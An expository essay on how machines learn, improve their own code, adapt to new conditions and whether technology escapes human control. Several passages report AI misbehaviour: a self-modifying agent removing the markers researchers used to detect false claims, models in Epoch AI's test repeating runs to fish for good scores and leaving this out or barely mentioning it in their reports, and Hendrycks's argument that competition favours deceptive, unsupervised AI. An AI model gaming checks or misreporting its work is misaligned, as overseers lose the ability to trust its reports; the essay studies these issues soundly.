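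Another approach is to change fewer weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a small language model a large table of memory slots, of which it uses only a few for any piece of text. To teach the model new facts, they updated only the slots that those facts activated much more than ordinary text did. The model's score on a set of general questions then fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training and 71% after a common method that adds a small set of trainable weights, and it learned the new facts just as well. The method worked well for facts, but it is less clear that a complex skill, such as debugging a large program, would fit into a few slots.

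Forgetting hardly matters if the model needs to do only one thing. *TTT-Discover*, a method that Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in January 2026, keeps training a model while it works on a single problem. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, it improved a piece of code for the protein-structure program AlphaFold by more than 15% over the best human versions. The engineers who set the task said its strategy resembled that of the best people but was better executed. The people who ran it wanted the finished code, so it did not matter if the model lost other abilities.

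### Robots that practise

Robots need more help to practise than software does, because someone has to put objects back between attempts and stop the robot from breaking things. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general-purpose models to control robots, demonstrated this kind of practice in November 2025. Its robots first learned from people who steered them remotely through tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. The robots then practised by themselves. People took over when a robot was about to fail, and marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

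A second network learned from these records to estimate how close the robot was to finishing. The company used its estimates to label each action as better or worse than expected, trained the main model on both kinds, and then prompted it to produce the better kind. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the jobs completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on most tasks, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours.

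In another experiment, the robot had to fold a T-shirt so that the collar always faced up. After two rounds of 600 practice attempts, with no new demonstrations or corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. The robot learned how to do this by trial and error, but people had decided which way the collar should face.

In March 2026 the company described a later method that needs less practice. It leaves the large model fixed and trains a small network on top of it for the most delicate part of a job, such as inserting a screw or plugging in a network cable. After a few minutes to a few hours of supervised practice, the robots became up to three times faster at that part, and on some tasks they worked faster than when people steered them by hand.

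Its next model could attempt some jobs nobody had demonstrated. It had almost no training data on air fryers, but it could cook a sweet potato in one. It succeeded about 5% of the time in an early trial, and about 95% of the time after staff spent half an hour improving the wording of their instructions. The robot already had most of the necessary movements but lacked a good explanation of how to combine them.

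### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change would be an improvement. Such proofs are nearly impossible to find for practical software. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests each change instead of requiring a proof.

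The system starts with an archive containing one coding agent. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive and shows a language model the record of a task that the agent failed. The model suggests an improvement, which the agent makes by editing its own code. The new version attempts a set of programming problems. If it still works, it joins the archive, even if it did worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a standard test of software repairs, up from 20% at the start. On a second test, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

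The agent made sensible improvements that a programmer might have made. For example, it gained better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to produce several solutions and choose between them. It rewrote only the software around its language model, which stayed the same throughout. People chose the tests and wrote the procedure that ran the search.

Such a system can also improve its test score without fixing the problem being tested. Zhang and colleagues asked it to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have run tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the false claims.

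Successors from 2026 score higher and have fewer fixed parts. *Group-Evolving Agents* lets the agents in a group share what they have learned. It reached 71.0% on a version of the software repair test, close to the 71.8% reached by the best agent people had designed for it. *Hyperagents* also lets the system rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. The system developed ways to remember earlier results and track its own performance, which helped when the researchers moved it to a different kind of task. People still supplied its language model and the standard of success.

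### Could a model invent a better training method?

An AI system that improved the training of AI models could set off a feedback loop. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe how better software could lead to more capable systems, which would write still better software. They consider the evidence for this limited and suggest that a shortage of computing power could slow the loop. To close the loop, a system would have to find better ways of training its underlying model, not just rewrite its tools.

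Epoch AI tested this directly by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for the later stage of training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen, in which a model uses feedback on its own mistakes to teach itself. On a generous count, Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training, and the figure was 15% for the same amount of training time. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, and Sol's gain seems to have come from methods it already knew.

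Both write-ups were misleading. When the models could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs. If scores vary by chance, the best of ten runs looks better than a typical one even when the method does nothing. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but it mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its report.

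Newer models had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, but didn't say so in its report. It also searched the code it had received for the method's initials. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method too, but gave up after several poor results. Neither model matched the original, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble both thinking of the idea and carrying it out.

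The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a published method is one success among many human attempts, and most researchers with the same computing budget would not have invented it either. But another test had a similar result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents spent up to six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a commentary on that study, lists lack of creativity and judgement among agents' current limits.

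### Do machines only recombine human examples?

These failures fit the common claim that language models can only rearrange what people have already written. Much of what Voyager did also fits that claim, as does the engineers' remark that TTT-Discover's strategy resembled that of the best people.

Machines could already acquire skills nobody programmed into them by 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without studying any human games. It started with the rules and random moves, then played millions of games against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, and AlphaGo Zero was not a language model.

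The mathematics of 2026 is a better test for language models, because it includes two problems for which nobody had an answer the models could copy. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture fails in three or more dimensions. That conjecture concerned rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It held that if a certain quantity calculated from the rule is a non-zero constant, another such rule can reverse it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

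Defenders of the claim can reply, with some justification, that the proofs still rely on human ideas. In November a committee of five experts accepted an OpenAI proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. The committee's report, by Douglas, Gross and colleagues, also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. But human mathematicians build on earlier work too, and if combining known ideas into a new result counts as recombination, so does most human mathematics. The narrower claim, that models can only reproduce solutions people already have, is wrong.

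Differences in feedback probably explain much of why the models succeeded in mathematics but failed with training methods. A proof checker can reject a faulty step within seconds and is very hard to exploit. A training run takes hours and its score varies by chance, and the models in Epoch AI's test exploited that variation.

People also chose the problems. Erdős posed his question about the distances between points 80 years before a machine answered it, and mathematicians had spent decades establishing which questions mattered. None of these experiments tested whether a model could identify such a question itself.

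## Can machines adapt to conditions they were not prepared for?

A machine that does its task well can still fail when its surroundings change or part of it breaks. A walking robot may step onto ice or lose a leg, and a household robot may have to make a bed of an unfamiliar height. The task is the same, but the old way of doing it no longer works.

### Ashby's homeostat

Ordinary feedback can correct for some changes. When an aircraft rolls to the right, the autopilot moves the ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings, to roll it back. It can keep doing this in rough air. But if a mechanic has connected the ailerons the wrong way round, the autopilot's correction increases the roll, which leads to a bigger correction, and so on until the aircraft turns over. The autopilot has the wrong rule for responding to a roll and no way to change it.

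In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could change the rule it followed. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet swung from the centre, the more current its unit sent to the other three, which moved their magnets. After someone moved the magnets, they returned to the centre if the connections between the units were suitable and swung further out if they were not. When a magnet had swung about 45 degrees, a switch moved to a new set of connections, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch kept moving until it reached a position that held the magnet within bounds. Four switches with 25 positions each gave 390,625 possible combinations.

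*A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* calls this arrangement a double feedback loop. The inner loop moves the magnets, and the outer loop changes the connections when the inner loop fails. An autopilot of this kind would at first make the roll worse, then, if it had enough time, try new connections until it found some that levelled the aircraft. Di Paolo (2006) describes a later robot based on the same idea, which steered towards light and could adapt when its left and right vision were swapped.

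The homeostat could recover from faults that Ashby had not foreseen, but it searched blindly, and Ashby decided what counted as out of bounds.

### When a cue stops working

Machines that learn from examples also face distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it meets in use. Suppose a household robot has to sort equal numbers of clean and dirty towels. In the homes where it trained, 95% of the dirty towels were on the floor and 95% of the clean ones were on a shelf. The robot can also look for stains, which gives the right answer 90% of the time in any home. The odds of being right are therefore 19 to 1 for position and 9 to 1 for stains. If errors in the two cues are independent, the best policy in training is to go by position whenever the cues disagree, which makes the robot right 95% of the time.

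The robot then moves to a home where the owner piles clean towels on the floor and keeps most of the dirty ones in a basket on a shelf. If position now indicates the wrong answer 90% of the time, the robot's accuracy falls to 10%, because it sorts by position. If it had sorted by stains, it would still be 90% accurate. The robot gets no feedback to learn from, because nobody tells it that it is putting clean towels in the wash.

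### Varied training and recent experience

If people in the training homes had kept their towels in more varied places, position would have been a weaker cue and the robot would have learned to rely on stains. Real variety is expensive, so developers often create it in simulation by randomly changing conditions such as the friction of the floor, the weight of objects and the strength of the motors. A controller that works across the whole range has a good chance of working in the real world too. Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, trained the controller for its robots' basic movements in more than 200,000 varied simulations and then moved it directly to real robots, according to the company's *Introducing Helix 02*. The method prepares a robot for combinations of conditions that nobody has tested, but engineers still have to choose what to vary, and they may simulate many kinds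 of floor without ever simulating a missing foot.

A gait that is safe on both ice and carpet may be slow on carpet. A robot can do better by working out which surface it is on. If it told a leg to push back and the foot slid further than expected, the floor is probably slippery. A controller with a memory of the last few seconds can use this evidence to change how the robot walks, without any change to the controller's weights.

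DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team developed this approach extensively in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The team extended XLand, the simulated world of *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), by adding rules that it could hide from the agent. For example, when a yellow sphere came near a black cube, both might be replaced by a purple cube and a new black cube. The agent received a goal and had several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds each. The world reset after each attempt, but the agent kept its memory, so it could experiment first and then use what it had found.

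On tasks it had not met in training, the agent found solutions within minutes, about as fast as trained human players. This speed depended on more than four billion steps of training, or about 17 years of play at the agent's rate of 7.5 steps a second. During training, an automatic procedure chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. The hidden rules in the tests were new, but they were of the same kind it had practised discovering. The agent did not retain what it had found when it moved to the next task.

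### A robot that loses a leg

A third method is to give the robot a large stock of behaviours in advance and let it search them when something goes wrong. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, did this with a six-legged robot. A program tried 40 million ways of walking in simulation, which took about two weeks on one computer. It sorted them by the share of time each leg spent on the ground, with five possible values per leg, giving 5⁶, or 15,625, kinds of gait. It kept the fastest gait it found of each kind, about 13,000 in total.

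When the real robot slows down, it tries the stored gait that looks most promising and measures its speed. It then revises its predictions for similar gaits. After a single test, and ignoring measurement error, the new prediction for a gait is

its simulated speed + *s* × (measured speed − simulated speed of the gait just tested)

where *s* is 1 for an identical gait and close to 0 for a very different one. Suppose the robot tests a gait that reached 0.30 metres per second in simulation, and it manages only 0.05 because it relies on a broken leg. A similar gait (*s* = 0.8) with a simulated speed of 0.29 drops to 0.09. A very different gait (*s* = 0.1) with a simulated speed of 0.27 drops only to about 0.25, so the robot is likely to try that next. One bad result can therefore rule out hundreds of gaits that depend on the same leg, whereas the homeostat learned nothing from a failed setting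 except that it had failed. The robot also gives some preference to gaits whose speed is uncertain. It stops when it finds one that reaches 90% of the best speed it still predicts.

In separate tests, Cully and colleagues shortened one of a robot's legs, cut the power to one, removed one and removed two. The robot typically recovered after eight trials and 66 seconds, and nearly always within about two and a quarter minutes, without identifying what had broken. With one leg missing, it walked at 0.21 metres per second, about two-thirds of its undamaged speed, compared with 0.04 using a standard hand-designed gait. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a later method that also learns a model of how the damaged robot moves and uses it to plan each action.

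People still had to supply the simulator, the way of sorting gaits and the measure of success. The stopping rule could also let the robot accept a very poor walk, because the robot compares a gait with its remaining predictions, which fall as tests go badly. It could detect that it needed rescuing only if somebody had set a minimum speed.

### Homes the robot has never entered

Homes are a harder test, because furniture, objects and layout all differ at once. In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence put wheeled, two-armed robots into three homes that were not in their training data and told them to do chores such as putting dishes in the sink or clothes in a laundry basket. The robots did this consistently, and many of the chores took two to five minutes. The company had collected about 400 hours of data from similar robots in about 100 homes, along with data from other kinds of robot and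 from the web.

The researchers also varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104 while keeping the amount of data the same. Performance in mock homes generally improved with more places. With 104, the model did about as well as one that had trained on the test homes. This is good evidence that training in many different places can replace training in a particular home. But unfamiliar drawer handles still caused trouble, and the robot sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

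In September 2026 Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes, on tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of the trials. The Chinese outlet 爱范儿 gives the count as 237 out of 420 in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A robot had to put away all of the 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure, according to 腾讯科技 (Tencent Technology) in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Physical Intelligence gave credit for partly finished jobs, so the two companies' scores are not comparable.

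Figure had trained the robots on all three chores in other places, so only the homes and objects were new. It attributes the result to first training the model on a large collection of recordings of human behaviour. A version without that step succeeded in 9% of trials. However, that version started from random weights, while Figure's previous model had started from a ready-made model of images and language, so the gap between 9% and 56% probably overstates the advantage over normal practice. Comparing Helix 2.5 with the previous model is more useful. The previous model needed data from the place where it would work, and Helix 2.5 matched its success rate without such data.

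A 56% success rate is still low for a household. If the three chores were equally hard and failures were independent, a robot would complete all three on about 18% of days. In *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), Rivière and Denain found that most robot demonstrations did not show transfer to new settings, with laundry and tidying as the main exceptions. Warehouse robots that pick up varied items succeed more than 99% of the time, largely because companies can design the warehouse around them. BMW similarly adapted its South Carolina factory for an earlier Figure robot by adding safety barriers and improving the wireless network.

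### New bodies and changed software

Moving a skill to a different robot is like recovering from damage, since the old movements no longer produce the old results. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested a later Physical Intelligence model that had learned folding from other robots but had no laundry training data for the robot being tested. It folded a T-shirt about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts at steering that robot. The model can also receive a computer-generated picture of how the scene should look a few moments later, which plausibly helps because a picture of a folded sleeve doesn't specify how a particular arm should move.

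Machines can adapt to conditions they were not prepared for only some of the time. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which outside customers upload data from their own robots and use it to train the company's models further. Customers would not need to do this if the models could already handle any new robot.

Software agents have an advantage when their surroundings change, because software often reports what went wrong. If a payment service renames a field, it returns an error message that the agent can use to correct its request. A change that produces no error is more dangerous. If the service starts reporting amounts in cents instead of dollars, every request still succeeds, and an agent could mistake a $20 refund for one of $2,000. The best models can work out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but the rules of those games stay fixed,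 so this is little evidence that a model would notice a rule changing halfway through a job.

### Can the machine tell that it is out of its depth?

In principle, the towel robot could detect its own problem. Position and stains disagreed about 14% of the time in its training homes, but they disagree about 82% of the time in the new home. The robot can count the disagreements without knowing which towels are dirty, and a jump that large is a good reason to stop and ask the owner. This count is the kind of separate evidence that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp want designers to build in. The check only works if the robot has a second cue that the change has not affected.

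Machines in use differ in how they get human help with situations they cannot handle. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm, calls for a person in the rare cases when it cannot handle an item, Rivière and Denain report. Waymo's taxis also send requests for help, but during the San Francisco power cut too many sent them at once. Owners of NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated jobs, Salvador writes, so they have to predict which jobs will be difficult for the robot. A robot that keeps opening and closing the same drawer has not detected that it is stuck.

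Recognising failure could matter as much as reducing it. At a 56% success rate, a robot fails at 44 jobs in 100. If it recognised nine in ten of those failures and stopped to ask for help, its owner would get about 40 requests and face only about four unexpected messes. Figure's headline score would not show this improvement, because it would count both a robot that stops to ask and one that tears the sheets as failing to make the bed.

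### Adaptation and control

Adaptation makes a machine safer to leave unsupervised if it changes only how the machine does its job. A robot that loses a leg in a collapsed building and limps out needs less help and does no harm. It can work longer without human attention, which Olsen and Goodrich measure as neglect time. Refusing to let machines adapt would not preserve much human control, since an autopilot with reversed ailerons crashes even though it follows its designers' rule exactly.

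A machine that adapts can keep running outside the conditions it was tested in, and its adjustments can hide the reason it had to adapt. Bainbridge's controller hid a leak through ordinary feedback, by opening a valve further and further to make up for it. Ashby found another problem when he joined two of the homeostat's magnets with a glass fibre. The machine became unstable, then searched until it found settings that worked with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again. A machine that has adapted to a fault may therefore fail when someone repairs the fault, unless it has reported what it changed.

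An adaptive machine may also treat a person's correction as a disturbance. If a worker held back Cully and colleagues' robot to keep it away from a ledge, the robot would detect only a loss of speed and might search for a gait that restored it. The worker would have less control than over a robot that simply slowed down, even though the robot would not be resisting on purpose. Designers can prevent this by keeping the stop command and the limits on speed and area outside the part of the system that adapts. With those safeguards and a reliable way to ask for help, adaptation mostly makes a machine safer to leave alone. The robots that now work in unfamiliar homes have not yet been shown to ask for help reliably.

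## Why do some thinkers say technology escapes human control?

A stop command and a speed limit help people control one machine, but several writers claim that technology as a whole can be out of control even if every machine obeys its user. By "technology as a whole" they mean the machines, methods and organisations a society relies on, and how these develop over decades.

*Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) draws a small-scale example of technology escaping human control from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s, a schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to the area for fishing trips, and herders soon bought their own because the machines let them do the yearly roundup in one operation. They stopped staying with the animals through the winter, so tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant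 females. Families that couldn't afford a snowmobile and its upkeep sold their animals and gave up herding, and a community of near equals soon had clear winners and losers. The herders had freely chosen to buy the snowmobiles and could steer them, but nobody had chosen the result, and making each machine easier to control would not have prevented it.

### Depending on machines

The English writer Samuel Butler made an early version of the argument in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a partly playful letter to The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. He argued that machines improve far faster than animals and plants. People keep and develop the machines that serve them best, so he thought usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes living things. He also noted that people keep making machines more self-regulating, and he expected this power to become for machines what intellect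 is for humans. He saw more and more people spending their lives tending machines. He concluded that machines would eventually rule people and keep them much as people keep horses and dogs, on the whole kindly.

Butler accepted that machines would need people to feed, repair and build them, at least until they could reproduce. This didn't reassure him, because people needed machines just as badly. He called for the destruction of every machine and said that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

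Butler's premise that people depend on machines has held up well, since no large city could now feed itself without them. His step from dependence to servitude is much weaker. A farmer depends on wheat and spends a lifetime tending it, but still decides how much to sow. And if machines spread because they are useful to people, then people are breeding them, as they breed dogs. Butler's conclusion would follow only if something other than human wishes began to determine which machines spread.

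### Too fast to correct

By 1960 machines could do some of the regulating that Butler had imagined. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, thought Butler's warning had become more serious. The argument of Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, runs roughly as follows:

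1. Machines do some tasks much faster than people can.
2. To prevent a disaster, a person needs to find out in time that something is wrong, as well as having a way to stop the machine.
3. A machine that learns reaches its decisions by steps its designers may not understand until long after it has acted.
4. The goal people give a machine can differ from what they really want.
5. A machine can therefore do great harm in pursuing its goal before anyone knows to stop it.

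Wiener describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. It bankrupts its owner by making unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. Similarly, a machine that learned strategy from war games could win on points in a way that destroys the nation.

Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program had learned to beat him, replied in the same journal a few months later. He argued, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's or follow from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Samuel (1981) still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and objected to blaming the computer for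 human failings.

Samuel's reply works better against Butler than against Wiener. Wiener's bottle factory has no will of its own, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it to. Samuel's claim that nothing new comes out of a machine is also hard to maintain now that AI models have settled open mathematical problems. One could defend the claim by saying that whatever follows from an instruction was already in it, but the factory owner still could not foresee what would follow.

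A better reply to Wiener is that people can set limits in advance. A rule that stopped production when the warehouse was full would have saved the factory, no matter how slowly its owner reacted. Such rules protect only against harms that somebody has thought of, so Wiener's argument still applies to unforeseen harms.

Wiener also noticed the opposite mismatch. Science develops so slowly compared with a human life that a scientist can see only a small part of the process and can hardly judge where it is leading. This applies to technology as a whole, where the damage may take longer than a person's career to appear.

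### Growth that needs no particular inventor

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the most sweeping version of the claim in *The Technological Society* (1954). He wrote about *la technique*, meaning all the methods that people have refined for efficiency, from assembly lines to advertising campaigns. Winner finds three premises in his argument: people everywhere want better techniques and adopt them, organised groups in every field work to supply them, and each new technique makes others possible, as the internal combustion engine did for the car and the submarine. Ellul concluded that technique grows by itself, at an accelerating rate, and that it hardly matters who makes a particular advance. He also thought that people don't really choose between techniques, because they take the most efficient one, and a machine could make the same comparison.

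The best evidence for the claim that technology escapes human control is how often several people invent the same thing at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both arrived at the telephone in 1876. The physicist Werner Heisenberg later recalled that when he and other captured German scientists heard about the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, he argued that somebody else would have discovered nuclear fission within a few years if Otto Hahn had not. If so, a scientist who refuses to do the work may only delay the discovery.

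Heisenberg's argument that someone else would have discovered fission anyway is convincing where many teams are working on the same problem with the same tools. But it covers only the discovery. Building the bomb took an enormous government project, and dropping it took a further decision. Winner objects that Ellul treats invention and use as if they were the same. Even the willingness to adopt better techniques depends on the society. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine and a cart that ran on wooden rails, but the ancient world used them only as a toy and a piece of stage machinery.

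Ellul answered such examples by agreeing that individuals make choices but holding that their choices have no visible effect at the most general level of analysis. This protects his theory but makes it hard to say what evidence could count against it. Winner complains that evolutionary theorists of technology leave human decisions out of their categories and then conclude that humans play no part, and he asks whether Ellul makes the same mistake. According to *Autonomous Technology*, an encyclopedia entry that shares its title with Winner's book, Winner eventually decided that Ellul had ignored human agency. In Winner's view, people let technology get out of control by failing to treat it as a political matter, so they could also do something about it.

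Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, defends a milder and more optimistic version of this view in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He calls the system of tools, software, laws and culture the "technium". He argues that it has tendencies of its own, such as towards greater complexity and diversity, and cites as evidence that the same things are often invented more than once. By "wants" he means these tendencies, not conscious desires. He considers the telephone inevitable, but not any particular kind of telephone, and believes that banning a technology usually only delays it.

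Kelly's version is more plausible than Ellul's because it leaves the details to people. But it also gives up much of the claim that technology escapes control, since the details may matter most. One telephone network may record every call while another records none, and Kelly's theory doesn't predict which a country will get.

### Choices that commit people to more than they chose

Winner describes three ways in which people can lose control through their own decisions, without relying on Ellul's laws. The first, the technological imperative, rests on two premises. A technology works only if its surroundings meet its requirements, as cars need roads, fuel and repair shops, and people come to rely on the technology for things they cannot easily do without. To keep using it, they must supply whatever it needs, including things they would never have chosen separately. A society could give the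 technology up, but doing so gets harder as more of life is arranged around it.

The Skolt herders experienced technological drift. People introduce many technologies for narrow purposes, the technologies interact, and their combined effects exceed what anyone foresaw or can regulate. The change has often already happened by the time the people who lose out have organised. Winner adds that drift is partly deliberate, because people expect a new technology to bring unplanned benefits and so seldom try to restrict it to its original purpose.

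In reverse adaptation, people adjust their ends to fit the means they already have. Winner describes five ways large organisations do this. They control their markets, influence the politicians who are supposed to regulate them, look for a new mission when the old one is finished, create demand for what they supply, or announce a crisis that only their own growth can solve. His example of looking for a new mission is NASA after the Moon landings. Some organisations combine these methods, as power companies did in the 1970s when they advertised luxury electrical appliances while warning of an energy crisis.

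Winner often writes as if "the system" did these things, although he says people are present and thinking throughout. NASA's managers had careers to protect, and its contractors had employees to pay. One possible remedy, then, is to change what those people gain from expansion. Winner is less hopeful, since he thinks any sensible person in charge would face the same pressures and make much the same decisions.

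### A test that changed what schools taught

Winner's example of American college entrance tests is useful because the story continued after he wrote. The original end was to find out which applicants were ready for college, and the means was a four-hour multiple-choice exam that students filled in with a pencil and a computer scored. This was cheap and fast, and it held students from thousands of schools to one standard. But the computer could not mark an essay, so the main test did not require one.

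Schools adjusted education to fit the test that was meant to measure it. Winner reports that many students in their last year spent much of their time practising for the test, and that educators worried about a decline in basic writing. An official at the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would not value writing unless the test required it. Although nobody had decided that writing was unimportant, the limits of a marking machine had influenced what teenagers learned.

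In 2005 the College Board added a 25-minute handwritten essay to the SAT. Les Perelman, who taught writing at MIT, found that longer essays tended to get higher marks, and markers were instructed not to penalise factual errors. A student could therefore do well by filling the pages with confident, invented detail. The reform brought writing into the test, but in a form that markers could grade within a few minutes, so students had a reason to adapt their writing to the test too.

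The College Board made the SAT essay optional in 2016 and dropped it for most students in 2021. Many universities stopped requiring the SAT during the pandemic. MIT brought the requirement back in 2022, after its admissions staff concluded that scores helped them predict who would cope with its mathematics courses.

The case is strong evidence that a means can reshape its end without anyone intending it, but weaker evidence for Winner's further claim that institutions lose the ability to reconsider their ends. MIT dropped the test, looked at the results and decided that the test did serve its original purpose. But most universities did not try dropping the test until a pandemic made testing difficult, more than forty years after Winner's book.

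### Competition

In essays from the 1990s onwards, the English philosopher Nick Land argues that markets and machines speed up each other's development. Firms invest their profits in better machines, which bring more profit and make markets faster and better at calculating. This is positive feedback, in which each change leads to a larger one. If governments try to slow the process, investors move their money elsewhere. Land concludes that the process will accelerate until it no longer depends on people. "Machinic Desire" (1993) describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by artificial intelligence.

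Profit and better machines are linked, and countries that regulate alone do face pressure. But positive feedback eventually meets a limit, such as a shortage of energy or customers. Markets also rely on courts and police to enforce contracts, so governments support the process as well as restraining it. Land needs to show that no limit will take effect before people lose their influence, but he mostly just asserts it.

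Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023) that competition favours AI systems that act with less human control. Natural selection occurs when traits vary, pass from one generation to the next, and affect how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers produce many versions, build new ones from old ones, and abandon those that customers don't want. If a company that lets its AI agents act without approval works faster and more cheaply than its rivals, the rivals must copy it or shrink. Systems with more freedom then spread even if every manager would prefer to be cautious. Hendrycks also expects selection to favour systems that are good at keeping themselves in use, including by deception.

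Even a modest advantage can be enough for agents that work without approval to spread through an industry. Suppose they make up 1% of the industry's agents, and the ratio of these agents to the rest grows by 10% each month. The ratio would start at 1:99 and reach 1:1 after about four years. Half the industry's agents would then be working without approval, although nobody had made that decision for the industry.

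This fills a gap in Butler's argument, because competition between companies can select machines that no individual user would have preferred. The American critic Lewis Mumford had already explained why replacing staff with machines matters. As Hong recounts, he wrote in 1964 that the great weakness of authoritarian systems had always been their dependence on people, who sometimes disobeyed. An army or a tax office can do only what enough of its staff are willing to do. Automation removes this restraint, and its loss is also a central concern in recent work on gradual disempowerment.

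Hendrycks's conclusion depends on whether companies gain an advantage by leaving agents unsupervised. If these agents make expensive mistakes, or regulators fine the companies that use them, the monthly advantage can disappear or reverse, and supervised agents then spread by the same arithmetic. Driverless taxis have shown that the advantage can be lost or kept, since an accident led Cruise to suspend its service, while Waymo kept expanding with fewer remote assistants per car. Hendrycks himself recommends regulation and international cooperation, which makes sense only if people can still change which agents succeed in competition.

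### Designs that people fought over

Historians and sociologists have replied by studying how particular technologies were shaped. The best-known case is Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's study of the bicycle. In the nineteenth century, the modern design competed with one with a very large front wheel. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and daring, but many other riders found it dangerous. The encyclopedia entry *Autonomous Technology* explains that the modern design won because people came to see the bicycle as transport instead of sport. Efficiency alone couldn't have decided which design won, since people first had to agree on what a bicycle was for.

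David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984), a history of automatic machine tools in the United States, compares two ways of controlling them. One method recorded a skilled machinist's movements as he made a part, then played them back. The other, numerical control, used instructions that engineers wrote in an office. Noble argued that managers and the US Air Force favoured numerical control partly because it took decisions away from workers on the shop floor. If he was right, a change that seemed technically necessary was partly management's choice.

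The encyclopedia entry gives the usual defence of Ellul, which is that his theory is about the whole system, so the shape of one bicycle is irrelevant. This is partly fair, since either method would have left American factories more automated. But the choice between them affected how much control machinists kept over their work. A theory that leaves out all such differences can't show that people lack control over the things they care about.

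### Technologies that societies stopped

Societies have also stopped technologies, including some that powerful organisations wanted. Winner mentions the American supersonic airliner among the projects that served the aerospace industry's need for work, but Congress cut off its funding in 1971 despite the jobs at stake. Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, then held a referendum in 1978 in which 50.5% voted against using it, and the plant never opened. It is hard to think of a case where the technological imperative should have been stronger, since the money was spent and the reactor was ready. The voters still needed electricity, though, so they had rejected only one way of supplying it.

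Winner seems to have underrated the pause that molecular biologists called in some of their DNA research in 1974 and 1975. He was unimpressed because it was so short, but the research resumed under new rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments.

The most successful example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments have phased out about 99% of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Many manufacturers replaced them with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but turned out to warm the climate. This harmful side effect is drift of the kind Winner describes, but governments responded by agreeing in 2016 to cut hydrofluorocarbons too.

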